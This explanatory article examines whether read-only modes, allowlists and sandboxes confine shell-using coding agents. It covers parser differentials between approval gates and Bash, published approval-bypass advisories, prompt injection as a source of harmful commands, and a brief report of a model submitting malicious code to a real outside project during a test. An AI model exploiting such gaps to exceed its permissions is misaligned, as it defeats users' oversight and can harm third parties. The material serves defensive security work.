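# Do read-only and allowlisted command permissions confine an AI agent that uses a shell?

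## How a coding agent's commands are approved

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work on someone's computer. The user describes a task, and the agent reads and edits the project's files, runs tests and checks the results, sometimes for hours. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Much of this work goes through a shell, a program such as Bash that reads a line of text, interprets it and starts other programs. Through a shell, a model can do nearly everything a developer can do at a keyboard, including deleting the user's work.

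Vendors let users restrict the commands an agent can run. Some agents have a read-only mode for looking at a project without changing it. Many keep an allowlist of commands that run without asking the user and a denylist of commands that the agent must not run. Whether an agent limited to an allowlist of read-only commands can still change anything depends on what happens to a command after a person or rule approves it.

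### From the model's text to the operating system

Suppose a user asks why a login page fails, and the model needs to find every file that mentions a particular function. The model cannot search a disk itself. It has only the conversation so far and any files and command output that the agent has already given it. From these, it chooses a command and writes it as a string in a request to use the shell, but nothing has run yet.

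The request goes to the harness, the program that gives the model tools, checks its requests and carries them out. The Claude Code and Codex programs that users install are harnesses; the model usually runs on the vendor's servers. The harness has access to the session's working folder, the settings files that apply there and any approvals the user gave earlier.

One part of the harness, the gate, allows the command, refuses it or refers it to the user. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of eight coding agents, formally defines the common design. The gate parses the command string *s* into simple commands, then applies its rules to the result. The decision, rules(parse(*s*)), is allow, ask or deny. If the decision is allow, the gate sends a shell the original string *s*, not the parsed version it checked. It may also select the confinement under which the shell runs.

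The shell then interprets the string from scratch. It separates the line into commands, replaces wildcards with file names and variables with their values, opens any file to which the line redirects output, and finds the program to start. All eight products that Li examined work this way. Seven start a new shell process for the approved text, and Roo Code passes the text to the shell in its terminal. The shell does not apply any of the gate's rules.

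When the search program starts, it receives a list of words from the shell. It also inherits environment variables, which are named settings that one program passes to the next, and may read its own configuration files. The program determines whether each word is the text to look for, a folder, or an option that turns on another feature. It then opens files through the operating system.

After a command is approved, the operating system still checks each request to open a file. It opens the file if the file's permissions allow access by the account running the program, and otherwise returns an error. Nothing in the request indicates that a language model wrote the command, that a gate approved it as a search, or that the user wanted no changes. A sandbox, which is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program and any programs it starts, can add a stricter check. Without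 one, only the account's ordinary permissions restrict which files the program can open.

Finally, the harness returns the program's output to the model as text, and the model proposes its next command. Approval therefore applies to the text of a command early in this sequence, but the command's effects depend on how the shell, the program and the operating system then handle that text.

### Allow, refuse, refer

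According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks commands against three kinds of permission rules. An allow rule lets a matching command run immediately, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user before running it, and a deny rule blocks it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. A deny rule covering a cloud provider's entire command-line tool therefore also blocks a harmless listing command that a narrower allow rule would permit.

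Rules commonly match a command by its opening words, with a wildcard where the text may vary. The more words a rule fixes before the wildcard, the fewer commands it allows. In the version-control program Git, `git log *` allows only requests for history, while `git *` allows every Git command, including those that discard or publish work. When one line joins several commands, Claude Code splits the line and runs it without a prompt only if every part qualifies. Li found similar prefix or pattern rules in Roo Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode and Codex.

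Such a rule compares text, and a command that starts a given program can usually be written in more than one way. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule in its own product covers the form that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

If no rule matches, the session's mode determines how the command is handled. Claude Code also has a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only and, with some exceptions, runs without a prompt in every mode. Users can add an ask or deny rule for a command in the set, but they cannot edit the set.

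Because asking the user for approval interrupts the work, harnesses offer to remember the answer. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, the user can approve the command once or approve it and not be asked again. Claude Code saves the lasting approval as an allow rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to every later session anywhere in the same repository. In Anthropic's example, the user sees one test command, but the saved rule covers that command followed by any further words. If a line joins several commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

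Anthropic sensibly offers the option to save an approval as a lasting rule only where the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. The user still judges only one command, and the harness applies that judgement to later commands that the user never sees. Some rules do not come from the user, because a team can store its permission settings with the project's code and share them with every developer.

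In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user decides whether to approve a referred action. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. Auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to result from hostile text. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic does not present the classifier as a guarantee of safety. Manual approval also has a weakness, because users accept 93% of manual prompts, according to an Anthropic engineering post.

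Codex offers a similar reviewing model as an option. By default, it sends approval requests to the user, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026.

The harness enforces the decision, no matter who makes it. An instruction to the model, such as "only look at files", influences what the model attempts but does not change what Claude Code permits. An instruction and a permission rule can have the same wording, so anyone who sets permissions needs to distinguish between them.

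### Whose rights the command carries

When the gate allows a command, the shell and the programs it starts normally run under the user's account. The search program in the example needs to read only one folder, but without a sandbox it could also change any file the user can change, read the user's stored keys and passwords, and connect to any machine the user can reach.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their example is the Unix file system. To open a file, a program names it but presents no credential, and the system allows or denies the request based on the account the program runs under. They compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up to it.

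Miller and colleagues also explain why file permissions are set per account rather than per program. A system that keeps a list of permitted parties beside each file needs a name for each one. Running programs start and stop too quickly for anyone to maintain such lists, so in practice the lists contain user accounts, and every program under an account gets the same permissions. A coding agent's search program therefore has the same file permissions as the user's own text editor.

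Privilege escalation usually means that an ordinary user or program gains rights that the operating system had withheld, typically an administrator's, often by exploiting a fault in software that already has them. For a coding agent, the term covers any effect that the agent's permissions should have ruled out. Suppose the gate approves a command as a search, but the command overwrites a file in the user's home folder. The operating system allows the write because the user's account already had the right to make it, and the account gains no new rights. Only the harness set the boundary that the command crossed, so the breach won't appear among the requests that the operating system refused.

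The damage can be as bad as in the classical case, because an ordinary account can usually reach a developer's source code, signing keys and cloud passwords. Such failures are not rare. Li counted 171 public security advisories about bypasses of shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026, of which 113 concerned one open-source agent, OpenClaw, and 58 concerned ten mainstream products. These counts partly reflect how hard people have looked, so they are weak evidence of which product is safer.

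### Where a harmful command comes from

Agents sometimes run harmful commands by mistake. A model may misread a request or confuse a live database with a test copy. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes the deletion of branches from a remote Git repository, which a simple misunderstanding can cause.

Others begin with something the model has read. Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool output that steers the model as if it were an instruction. It is possible because the user's request and a stranger's file both reach the model as text, and the model may fail to treat them differently. Li lists repository files, build logs and issue trackers among the places where it can appear. In the example above, every line that the search finds goes back to the model and can influence the next command, so an attacker without access to the machine only has to put text where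 the agent will read it. By default, Codex searches a stored index of web pages instead of live ones, which reduces this exposure, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

A model can also choose a harmful action with no attacker involved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a project belonging to a real person outside the test during the institute's July test. In simulated replays, the model often kept attacking even in cases where it answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm real people.

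How well a list of rules works probably depends on where a command came from, even though the gate receives the same kind of string in each case. A model that has made a mistake will probably write the command in its usual form, which deny rules are written to match. An attacker, or a model still trying to finish a task, has a reason to try other forms after a refusal. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* treat deny patterns as guardrails against accidents, not as security against a determined program.

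### What can it touch, and when must it ask?

The same slides build the subject around two questions that users and products often treat as one: what the agent can touch, and when it must ask. The first is settled by a boundary, which should hold even when the agent is wrong about what a command does. The second is settled by a policy about interruptions. An agent with a narrow boundary can do little damage even if it never asks, while an agent that asks constantly can still do great damage after one careless approval.

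OpenAI's Codex has one setting that limits what the agent can do, called the sandbox mode, and another that determines when it must stop to ask the user, called the approval policy. Users can combine the two in several ways.

| Combination in Codex (June 2026) | What commands can touch | When Codex asks |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only browsing | Files, for reading | Before edits, commands or network access |
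| Read-only automated run | Files, for reading | Never |
| Standard preset | Files for reading; the project folder and temporary folders for writing; no network | Before edits outside the workspace or network access |
| Standard boundary, cautious approval | As in the standard preset | Before any command outside a set of known-safe reads |
| Full access | Whatever the account can | Never |

An approval in Codex can also move the boundary, since one of the things a user may approve is a command's leaving the sandbox.

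The division is less visible in Claude Code. Its permission rules mostly determine when the user sees an approval prompt. Deny rules do block matching requests, but none of the rules limits what a program does once the shell has started it. A separate sandbox sets those limits, and UT Austin describes it as off by default. The instructor's slides include his or her own settings as an example not to copy. These settings approve every shell command and rely on about twenty deny rules to catch the classic disasters. The instructor protects the work by habitually committing it, pushing it to a server and reviewing the changes. With these settings, the agent rarely asks for approval and can access nearly everything.

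Trouble also arises when the software uses one decision to determine both whether to prompt the user and whether to sandbox a command. Li found that in Codex version 0.171.0, when a user added an allow rule only to skip a prompt, matching commands also ran with no sandbox, even in a session the user had started in read-only mode.

The label "read-only" can describe either a sandbox restriction or an approval rule. Codex has a read-only sandbox mode that limits what a command can touch, while Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands that run without a prompt.

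## What a read-only permission promises

Vendors use "read-only" for at least four different controls. They may give the agent no shell, approve only commands they judge to be reads, put the agent in a planning mode, or have the operating system refuse writes. Each control fails differently, and some guarantee much less than the label suggests.

### Four controls with one name

The simplest control is to give the agent no shell. Claude Code users can define subagents, helper agents with their own instructions and tools. Anthropic's example is a reviewer with one tool for reading files and one for searching them, which can analyze documentation "but never accidentally modify" it. The claim is plausible because the reviewer can't send commands to a shell, and Anthropic notes elsewhere that Claude Code's built-in file tools run inside its own process and don't start arbitrary code.

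Users can also remove the shell from a whole session. In Claude Code, a deny rule for the entire Bash tool hides the tool from the model, while a deny rule for particular commands leaves it available and blocks only matching requests. Anthropic documents separate rules for Claude Code's PowerShell tool, which runs the Windows shell, so a session without Bash may still have a shell.

Anthropic describes Claude Code's built-in Explore agent as read-only and denies it the tools for writing and editing files. That restriction prevents changes only if the agent also has no shell, since a shell can write files too. Other settings can also give an agent more tools. According to Anthropic, if a user turns on memory for a subagent, it gains tools for reading, writing and editing files even when its definition doesn't list them.

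A list of read-only commands still lets the agent use a shell. Claude Code's built-in list covers programs that list, display, search and compare files, as well as read-only Git commands. Codex has a similar list, which applies under its most cautious approval policy. OpenAI says that Codex then asks before running any command that can change state or cause another program to run. In both products, the vendor has judged in advance what a command will do, and the harness relies on that judgement without monitoring the command as it runs.

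Planning modes are harder to pin down. Claude Code's plan mode tells the model to research a task and propose changes without making them, and it normally blocks file edits until the user approves the plan. The model can still run shell commands to explore the project. Anthropic describes three ways in which Claude Code may handle those commands:

- If the user started a terminal session with the option to bypass permissions, neither a prompt nor the classifier checks most commands, and edits aren't blocked either.
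- Otherwise, if auto mode is available, the classifier reviews the commands under the default settings, and those it approves run.
- In the remaining sessions, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside the built-in read-only list.

Two users who both see "plan mode" can therefore have very different protection. The mode ends when the user approves the plan, and one approval option lets the agent start work in auto mode. OpenAI instead advises Codex users who want to plan without making changes to switch to its read-only mode.

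That mode relies on the operating system. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, read access to a folder means commands can read files and list directories there but cannot create, modify, rename or delete anything. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits also apply to programs a command starts, such as Git, a package manager or a test runner. If the gate wrongly allows a command that writes, the write still fails as long as the sandbox is working.

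A sandbox's ban on writes covers only what runs inside the sandbox. OpenAI lists several things that Codex's permission profiles don't govern, including connected apps, browser control, tools supplied by outside servers, and commands the user has approved to run with wider access. Some sandboxes also allow writes. Anthropic says that commands in Claude Code's sandbox can, by default, write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. Turning on that sandbox limits where the agent can make changes but doesn't make the agent read-only.

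### Three promises

People who choose a read-only setting may want the agent to make no lasting changes, to run only programs they have approved, or to disclose nothing. A control can ensure one of these without ensuring the others.

Li's read-only policy permits 18 inspection programs, six Git subcommands and restricted forms of two other tools. It prohibits both making lasting changes to any file and launching any program outside that list.

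The ban on other programs matters even when no file changes. For example, a program that the gate never checked could send a request that deletes a remote database and leave no trace on the local disk. Li ran the test commands in containers without network access and compared the files before and after, so the file measurements cover only local changes. An administrator who wants remote systems left alone has to make that a separate requirement.

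| Control | No lasting change | No unapproved program | No disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shell | Yes, if no remaining tool can write | Yes, if no remaining tool can start programs | No, because the agent can read files |
| List of read-only commands | Only if the vendor's judgement is right for every command it approves | Same condition | No |
| Planning mode | Edits normally wait for approval; shell commands depend on the session | Depends on the session | No |
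| Operating-system ban on writes | Yes, for the files it covers | No, but any program that starts is under the same ban | Only with further limits on reading and the network |

### What counts as a violation

ParseGap, Li's framework for testing gates, compares a gate's decision on a command with what happens when the command runs, so the definition of failure doesn't depend on how suspicious the command looks.

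A command string *s* runs in a state σ, which consists of the project folder, the files outside it and the environment variables that the command inherits. Eff(*s*, σ) is the set of effects observed when Bash runs *s* in that state with no sandbox. It contains the programs that start and the lasting changes to the files that ParseGap monitors. A policy divides effects into permitted and prohibited ones. If *P* is the set of prohibited effects and δ(*s*) is the gate's decision, the gate commits a violation when

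δ(*s*) = allow and Eff(*s*, σ) ∩ *P* ≠ ∅.

An over-allow occurs when the gate allows a command that has at least one effect the policy prohibits. Under a read-only policy, this means the gate approves a command as read-only when it actually changes something or starts a program outside the permitted list.

Allowing a malformed attack that does nothing is not a violation. Neither is referring a command to the user, even if the user would have approved it. The definition assumes that Bash runs without a sandbox, so allowing a write can be a violation even on a machine where the sandbox would have stopped it. The definition therefore measures only the gate, and a product with a poor gate may still be safe if its sandbox blocks the writes that the gate allows.

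The promise is that no allowed command has a prohibited effect in any state. Formally, for every string *s* and every state σ, if δ(*s*) = allow, then Eff(*s*, σ) ∩ *P* = ∅. One observed violation disproves this, but tests can't prove it, because a clean run shows only that one command had no prohibited effect in one state. The same command may behave differently in another folder.

Git's status command is a hard case for the definition. Developers use it to see which files have changed, and most would call it a read. But it may also refresh and save the index, a file in the project's hidden Git folder that stores information about the files Git tracks. Git's developers call this write opportunistic. If the command can't get a lock on the index, it drops the refreshed information and the next command has to work it out again. The developers also warn that taking the lock may conflict with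 an operation the user is running.

Taken literally, Li's read-only policy forbids the refresh. Li tested ShellPlan, a stricter gate from the same study, on commands from recorded agent sessions. Under the read-only policy, ShellPlan allowed 348 commands, five of which changed a file, and that file was always the index. Li had committed before the test to counting both ways, so the result is 5 violations in 348 if every write counts and 0 if these refreshes don't.

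The exception is reasonable because refreshing the index changes neither the user's work nor the project's history. But it should stay narrow, because exempting the whole Git folder would be much riskier. That folder can also hold hooks, which are programs that Git runs automatically at certain points. Within the folder, Li exempts only index refreshes by the status and diff commands. Li's only other exception is for temporary files that the sorting program creates.

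A ban enforced by the operating system can work without the exception. OpenAI says that Codex keeps the Git folder read-only even in its standard mode, which lets the agent edit the rest of the project. `git status` should still give the right answer in that mode, since it doesn't need to save the refreshed index.

### Why a list of reads might confine an agent

The case for relying on a list of read-only commands is more than a hunch. It is an argument with four premises:

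1. The gate reads the command as the shell does.
2. An approved program only reads, whatever its arguments.
3. The program's surroundings do not alter what it does.
4. Nothing left behind runs later with more authority.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows, because the shell starts only programs that the gate checked, those programs only read, and no leftover file leads to a change later. But the argument has to hold for every command on the list, so someone must check the behaviour of each program that a vendor or user adds.

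The shell interprets the text again after the permission check, so it may run a command that the check missed. Nobody has approved that command, however carefully the allowlist was chosen. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Those checks help when parsing visibly fails, but not when the parser returns a wrong answer without an error.

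Whether a program only reads often depends on its arguments. Some programs that people use to view files can also write a file or start another program when given certain options. The user or gate approving a command may not see those options, because the shell can replace a wildcard with a file name that the program then treats as an option. For this reason, Claude Code in Manual mode asks about a wildcard in a command whose program has such options.

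The surroundings matter because a program can take instructions from places other than its command line. In the notation above, the effects change when σ changes, even though *s* stays the same. For example, Anthropic explains that Claude Code asks before a command that moves to another folder and then runs Git, because Git can run hooks that it finds there. Claude Code also asks in Manual mode when a command changes the variable that tells the shell where to look for programs. Li assumes that inherited environment variables and configuration outside the project are trustworthy, so ParseGap tests this premise only in part.

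The premise about things left behind is needed because few agents spend a whole session on approved reads, which leave nothing behind. The agent may also have a file-editing tool, the user may approve a write, or the gate may wrongly allow one. A file that does nothing when the agent writes it can take effect when another program runs it. OpenAI advises particular care with scripts, build steps, package-manager hooks and shell startup files, because other tools or users may later execute them outside the sandbox. The risk applies to any agent that can write files, even if the operating system limits where.

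A complete ban on writes depends on the operating system enforcing it on every process the agent starts, so the vendor does not have to understand every program on the list.

### Reading is enough to leak a secret

Even if all four premises hold and every approved command only reads, the agent can still open a file that contains a password. When the harness sends the file's contents to a model on the vendor's servers, the password leaves the machine. If hostile text then steers the model, the agent may pass the password to someone else.

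An early flaw in Claude Code shows how this can happen. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* (15 August 2025), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, versions before 1.0.4 treated too many commands as safe. An attacker who could get text into the model's context could make the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. A researcher with the username wunderwuzzi23 reported the flaw, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025).

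Anthropic released a fix in version 1.0.4 and sent it to users through automatic updates. It has since withdrawn versions before 1.0.24 and forced their users to update, so the flaw doesn't affect current users.

GitHub rated the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. This means an attacker could steal a file without altering anything on the machine, so the theft could happen without breaking a promise to make no lasting change.

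A gate could also pass Li's test and still have this kind of weakness. ParseGap records new processes and lasting changes to files. If a permitted program reads a secret and sends it elsewhere, ParseGap records no violation, because the process is permitted and leaves no files changed. Li says the study does not cover confidentiality, so a score of zero violations is not evidence that a gate protects secrets. The study's read-only policy even permits a program that prints environment variables, where developers often keep access keys.

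The same limit applies to CapScope, a harness that gives each agent its own set of permissions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, state that it "is not a confidentiality mechanism". An agent can read a file with one permission and copy its contents elsewhere with another, and both steps are allowed. CapScope limits which folders an agent can open with its file-reading tool, but the shell commands for listing and searching files may look outside those folders. Bouras and colleagues recommend running the commands in a sandbox when secrecy matters.

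Claude Code has a similar gap. Users can write rules that deny access to particular files. These rules cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognizes as opening a named file, but not a search of a folder that contains the file or a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends its sandbox to users who need to keep every process from accessing a file. According to its sandboxing guide, however, the sandbox by default lets commands read nearly the whole computer, so someone has to name the files or folders that commands may not read.

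Some of the exceptions to Claude Code's built-in list address disclosure. In Manual mode, it asks before listing running processes in a way that could reveal their environment variables. On Windows, it also asks before running a read-only command that names a network location, because looking up the location can send the user's Windows credentials to another machine. A ban on writes would not prevent this leak, because the read itself causes it.

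Codex can also deny commands access to chosen files, and it turns network access off by default, which blocks the most direct way to send data out. OpenAI still labels its permission profiles as beta. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warns that, as of April 2026, the university had found that Codex could read almost anything on a computer regardless of its settings, despite OpenAI's documentation. Codex has changed considerably since then, so the warning may be out of date. A team that depends on this protection should test it on its own machines, using a dummy file rather than a real secret.

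## Whether the gate and the shell read the same command

The case for relying on a list of read-only commands depends on the gate parsing each command as the shell does. The two can parse a command differently even if every program on the list is harmless.

### What a shell does to a line

Take a line that prints a message:

`echo "Done; thanks, $USER"`

Bash processes it in a fixed order, which GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, sets out:

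1. Bash splits the line into words and operators, which are symbols with a special role, such as a semicolon between two commands. This semicolon is inside quotation marks, so Bash treats it as ordinary text and finds two words, `echo` and the message.
2. Bash groups the words into commands. Here there is only one.
3. Bash performs expansions, which replace parts of the line with other text. It replaces `$USER` with the name of the account, say Sam. In other lines it might replace a wildcard with matching file names, or run a command nested inside the line and put that command's output in its place.
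4. Bash removes the quotation marks, which have done their work.
5. Bash carries out any redirections, which connect a command's input or output to a file, and drops them from the list of words.
6. Bash runs the command with the words that remain. `echo` receives one argument and prints "Done; thanks, Sam".

Now suppose a gate splits the line at every semicolon, even inside quotation marks. It finds two commands, `echo` and `thanks,`. No rule allows `thanks,`, so the mistake only causes an unnecessary prompt to the user.

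It is dangerous for the gate to treat a semicolon as quoted text when Bash treats it as a separator. The gate approves what it reads as a harmless `echo`, and Bash also runs whatever comes after the semicolon. Quoting matters here because, according to GNU, the shell uses the quoting rules to decide what words and characters mean before it parses them into commands.

Even a gate that splits every line correctly has less information than the shell, because the command string doesn't contain the value of `$USER`. If the variable were unquoted, Bash could also split its value into several words, so the number of arguments might change after approval. Nested commands are worse. Bash runs them during expansion, before the outer program starts, so a rule that approves only the outer program doesn't cover everything Bash will run.

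As a precaution, a gate can refer any line with such features to the user. If it interprets them instead, it has to match Bash's behaviour exactly, including features that most developers never use.

### Comparing the two readings

Li's ParseGap study, from November 2026, measured how often gates read a command differently from the shell. It used differential testing, which means giving two programs the same input and looking for differences in how they handle it. The study covered Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex.

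For each command string, ParseGap runs the product's unmodified checking code and records the decision. It separately gives the string to Bash 5.2 in an isolated container, resetting the project folder before every run. It then records which programs start and any changes in the project or in two locations outside it.

This design avoids two likely sources of error. Rewriting a vendor's gate for testing might add or remove faults, and predicting a command's effects by reading it would rely on the researcher's own interpretation, which might differ from both the gate's and the shell's.

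Li counts a violation as a parse divergence when the commands and words that the gate finds in a string *s*, parse(*s*), differ from those that Bash finds, cmds(*s*), and the gate approves the command because of that difference. The gate that looked for a program called `thanks,` parsed its input differently from Bash but didn't approve anything, so that case wouldn't count.

Li traced the violations in the study to 17 causes. Seven were parser faults, one was a fault in how a product ranked its rules, and the rest involved program behaviour, confinement or permissive default settings.

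Several of the parser faults arise because the gate simplifies a line before checking it. Roo Code replaces arithmetic with placeholders and joins continued lines differently from Bash. Cline uses text patterns to mask parts of a command, which an attacker can exploit. Gemini CLI checks words against its denylist before the shell expands them. Continue can misidentify the words of a command when the line contains a redirection.

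Another fault is in tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser that several of the products use. For certain inputs, Bash runs two commands but the parser reports one. Li found that this hides the second command from both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI, and confirmed it with models running in the complete products. Deny rules can't block the hidden command because it is never checked against them. It also escapes Mistral Vibe's 15 hand-written checks for particular programs and its check on paths outside the project. Li reported the new defects to the vendors and the parser's maintainers on 22 November 2026 and is withholding the details during a 90-day disclosure period.

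Qwen Code has the rule-ranking fault, which even a perfect parser would not fix. Its check correctly detected a nested command and returned a decision to ask the user, but a later step let the user's allow rule for the outer command change "ask" to "allow".

### From over half to under 2%

One of Li's test sets contains 420 commands, each combining features of Bash's grammar in a different way. When Bash ran them, 405 had an effect that the read-only policy forbids. The gates allowed very different proportions of those 405.

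| Product and version tested | How the gate parses a line | Allowed, of 405 |
|---|---|---|
| Roo Code 3.54.0 | Splits it into words after rewriting parts of the text | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code 0.28.3 | tree-sitter-bash | 54.6% |
| Cline, 12 November 2026 | Text patterns | 44.0% |
| Gemini CLI 0.70.0 | tree-sitter-bash | 4.0% |
| OpenCode, 12 November 2026 | tree-sitter-bash | 3.7% |
| Continue, 12 November 2026 | Its own hand-written parser | 3.7% |
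| Codex 0.171.0 | A tree-sitter parser | 3.0% |
| Mistral Vibe 3.1.4 | tree-sitter-bash | 1.5% |

Parsing seems to make a large difference. Roo Code and Cline, which rewrite text or match patterns in it, allowed about half of the cases, while most of the products that build a full syntax tree allowed 4% or less. Qwen Code also builds a full tree but allowed more. Li attributes its high rates on two other test sets, 63.6% and 43.3%, to the rule-ranking fault, and that fault probably explains much of its result here too.

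A low figure can also come from caution. Codex's rules apply only to lines made of plain words and a few connecting symbols, so it doesn't have to interpret harder shell syntax. Codex and Mistral Vibe also referred more harmless reads to the user than the other products did.

These percentages don't estimate how often a gate fails in ordinary work. Li built the cases to break the policy, and a developer might use some of the combinations once a year or never. The percentages are even less useful for estimating an attacker's chances, because an attacker can choose the input and needs only one case that works. Mistral Vibe's 1.5% amounts to six such cases.

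The study covers Linux and one version of Bash. It excludes closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking, and neither Claude Code nor Cursor is among the eight products.

### The same fault in published advisories

The best evidence on products outside the study comes from public advisories. Li's inventory lists 171 advisories on approval bypasses, counting each published identifier once. The ones that don't concern OpenClaw involve Claude Code, Cursor, Roo Code, Mistral Vibe, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI, GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q and Ollama. The inventory includes every kind of shell-approval bypass, so it doesn't show how common parser faults are.

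Some individual notices do give a cause. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), the official record of one flaw, versions of Claude Code before 1.0.93 made errors in parsing shell commands. The errors involved one-letter program options and the variable that tells the shell where to split expanded text into words. An attacker could use these errors to get past the check for read-only commands and run arbitrary code, though doing so reliably required a way to put text into the model's context.

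Anthropic disclosed the flaw on 3 December 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) reports that users with automatic updates already had the fix by then, and credits the discovery to RyotaK at GMO Flatt Security. It lists a severity of 8.8 out of 10. *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 9.8 under version 3 of the same scoring system and 8.7 under version 4.

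That flaw is a direct counterexample to the first premise, because the gate checked a different command from the one that ran. The user had not approved a dangerous program, nor had the vendor put one on the list.

Claude Code had other flaws of this kind. In August 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) attributed a bypass of the approval prompt to "an error in command parsing". In February 2026, OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gave the same cause for another bypass. The wording is too general to show whether the bugs were related, but it shows that fixing one parsing error did not remove the others.

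A gate can also parse a command correctly for one shell when a different shell will run it. Many developers use Zsh, a shell that resembles Bash but has some syntax of its own. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24053 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Claude Code before version 2.0.74 misread one piece of Zsh syntax when it validated Bash commands. If the user ran Zsh, an attacker who could get text into the model's context could make Claude Code write files outside the working folder without a permission prompt. The same string would not have carried that risk for a Bash user, so whoever tests a gate should use the shell that their developers run.

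*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five advisories that appeared between 13 and 16 October 2026. In two of them, the gate parses a command differently from the shell. In Mistral Vibe before version 2.25.4, the parser found only a permitted command, but Bash unpacked a hidden one during expansion and ran it. Five months earlier, OSV's *CVE-2026-44462* (2026) described a bypass through the same kind of expansion in the code editor Zed.

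Mistral had released its fix on 12 September, a month before the advisory. Li tested an even newer version in November, and the fault in tree-sitter-bash still affected it. Mistral Vibe had the best result of the eight on the syntax cases, so carelessness by the vendor does not explain the problem.

The other October case is Roo Code. Its gate removes redirections from a line before checking the line against the allowlist. According to Cornelißen, it can remove too much, so that it approves a permitted command while Bash runs a forbidden one. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026) had reported that the gate also replaced some expressions with placeholders before searching for nested commands, so it missed commands inside those expressions. Neither flaw will be fixed, because Roo Code's developers archived the project in May 2026 and the affected version is the last. The extension still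 installs and runs, but anyone who uses it with automatic approval would be safer with a maintained product.

### An old problem in network security

Security researchers described this kind of failure long before coding agents existed. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied intrusion detection systems, which copied the traffic passing between machines and searched it for signs of an attack. A packet's effect depends on how the receiving machine handles it, and the detection system had to predict that from the packet alone.

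Ptacek and Newsham showed two ways to exploit a wrong prediction. In an insertion attack, the attacker sends packets that the monitor accepts but the receiving machine discards. If the monitor is searching for a particular word, the extra packets can break up that word in the monitor's copy, while the receiving machine gets it intact. In an evasion attack, the attacker uses a difference between the two systems to get packets past the monitor. The hidden command in Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI resembles evasion, since Bash runs a command that the gate didn't detect.

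They tested four of the most popular products, and all four were vulnerable to every type of attack. They argued that better engineering of the monitor couldn't fully solve the problem, because the traffic didn't contain enough information. For example, two operating systems might treat the same faulty packet differently, and a machine that had run out of memory would discard a packet that it would normally accept.

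A command gate has advantages over those monitors. It has the complete string, usually runs on the same machine as the shell, and can hold a command back until the check is finished. But it still can't always determine what the shell will run, because variables and file names also affect what the command becomes, and files can change between the check and the run.

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, defines parser differentials as cases in which two or more components of a system "fail to interpret input equivalently". The term comes from language-theoretic security, which treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language and is concerned with what kind of parser can recognize it. Slides from a 2015 keynote at the security conference TROOPERS trace the idea back to Ptacek and Newsham.

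Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, turned the idea into a method of giving two implementations the same input and starting state and listing the differences between the resulting parse trees. They used it to find serious flaws in the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In one case, a certificate authority read a site's full name, which ended in the attacker's own domain, and signed the certificate. Some browsers stopped reading at a special character in the middle of the name and accepted the certificate as PayPal's. The attack worked because each program consistently followed its own rules, and those rules differed.

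ParseGap applies much the same idea to gates and shells, except that it judges Bash's reading by what Bash does.

Sassaman and colleagues also draw on a mathematical result that, above a certain level of complexity, whether two grammars accept the same set of strings is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every pair. They place a language above that level if the value of one element can change the structure of another part of the string. Bash appears to qualify, because the writer of a command can choose the word that marks where a block of embedded text ends.

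This result rules out a general tool that could certify any gate against any shell, but it doesn't rule out a proof that one particular gate agrees with one particular shell. Satisfying the equation also isn't enough for a gate, which must find the same commands as the shell in each string as well as accept the same strings. Developers can still search for mismatches by fuzzing, which means running programs on many generated inputs. Ali (2025) presents a way to do this in *Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security*. Fuzzing can find mismatches, but it can't show that none remain.

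### Would a better parser be enough?

A vendor might argue that these are all ordinary bugs that a good enough parser would remove, and the test results partly support this. The gap between 55.8% and 1.5% is too large to dismiss, and vendors have usually fixed the published faults quickly.

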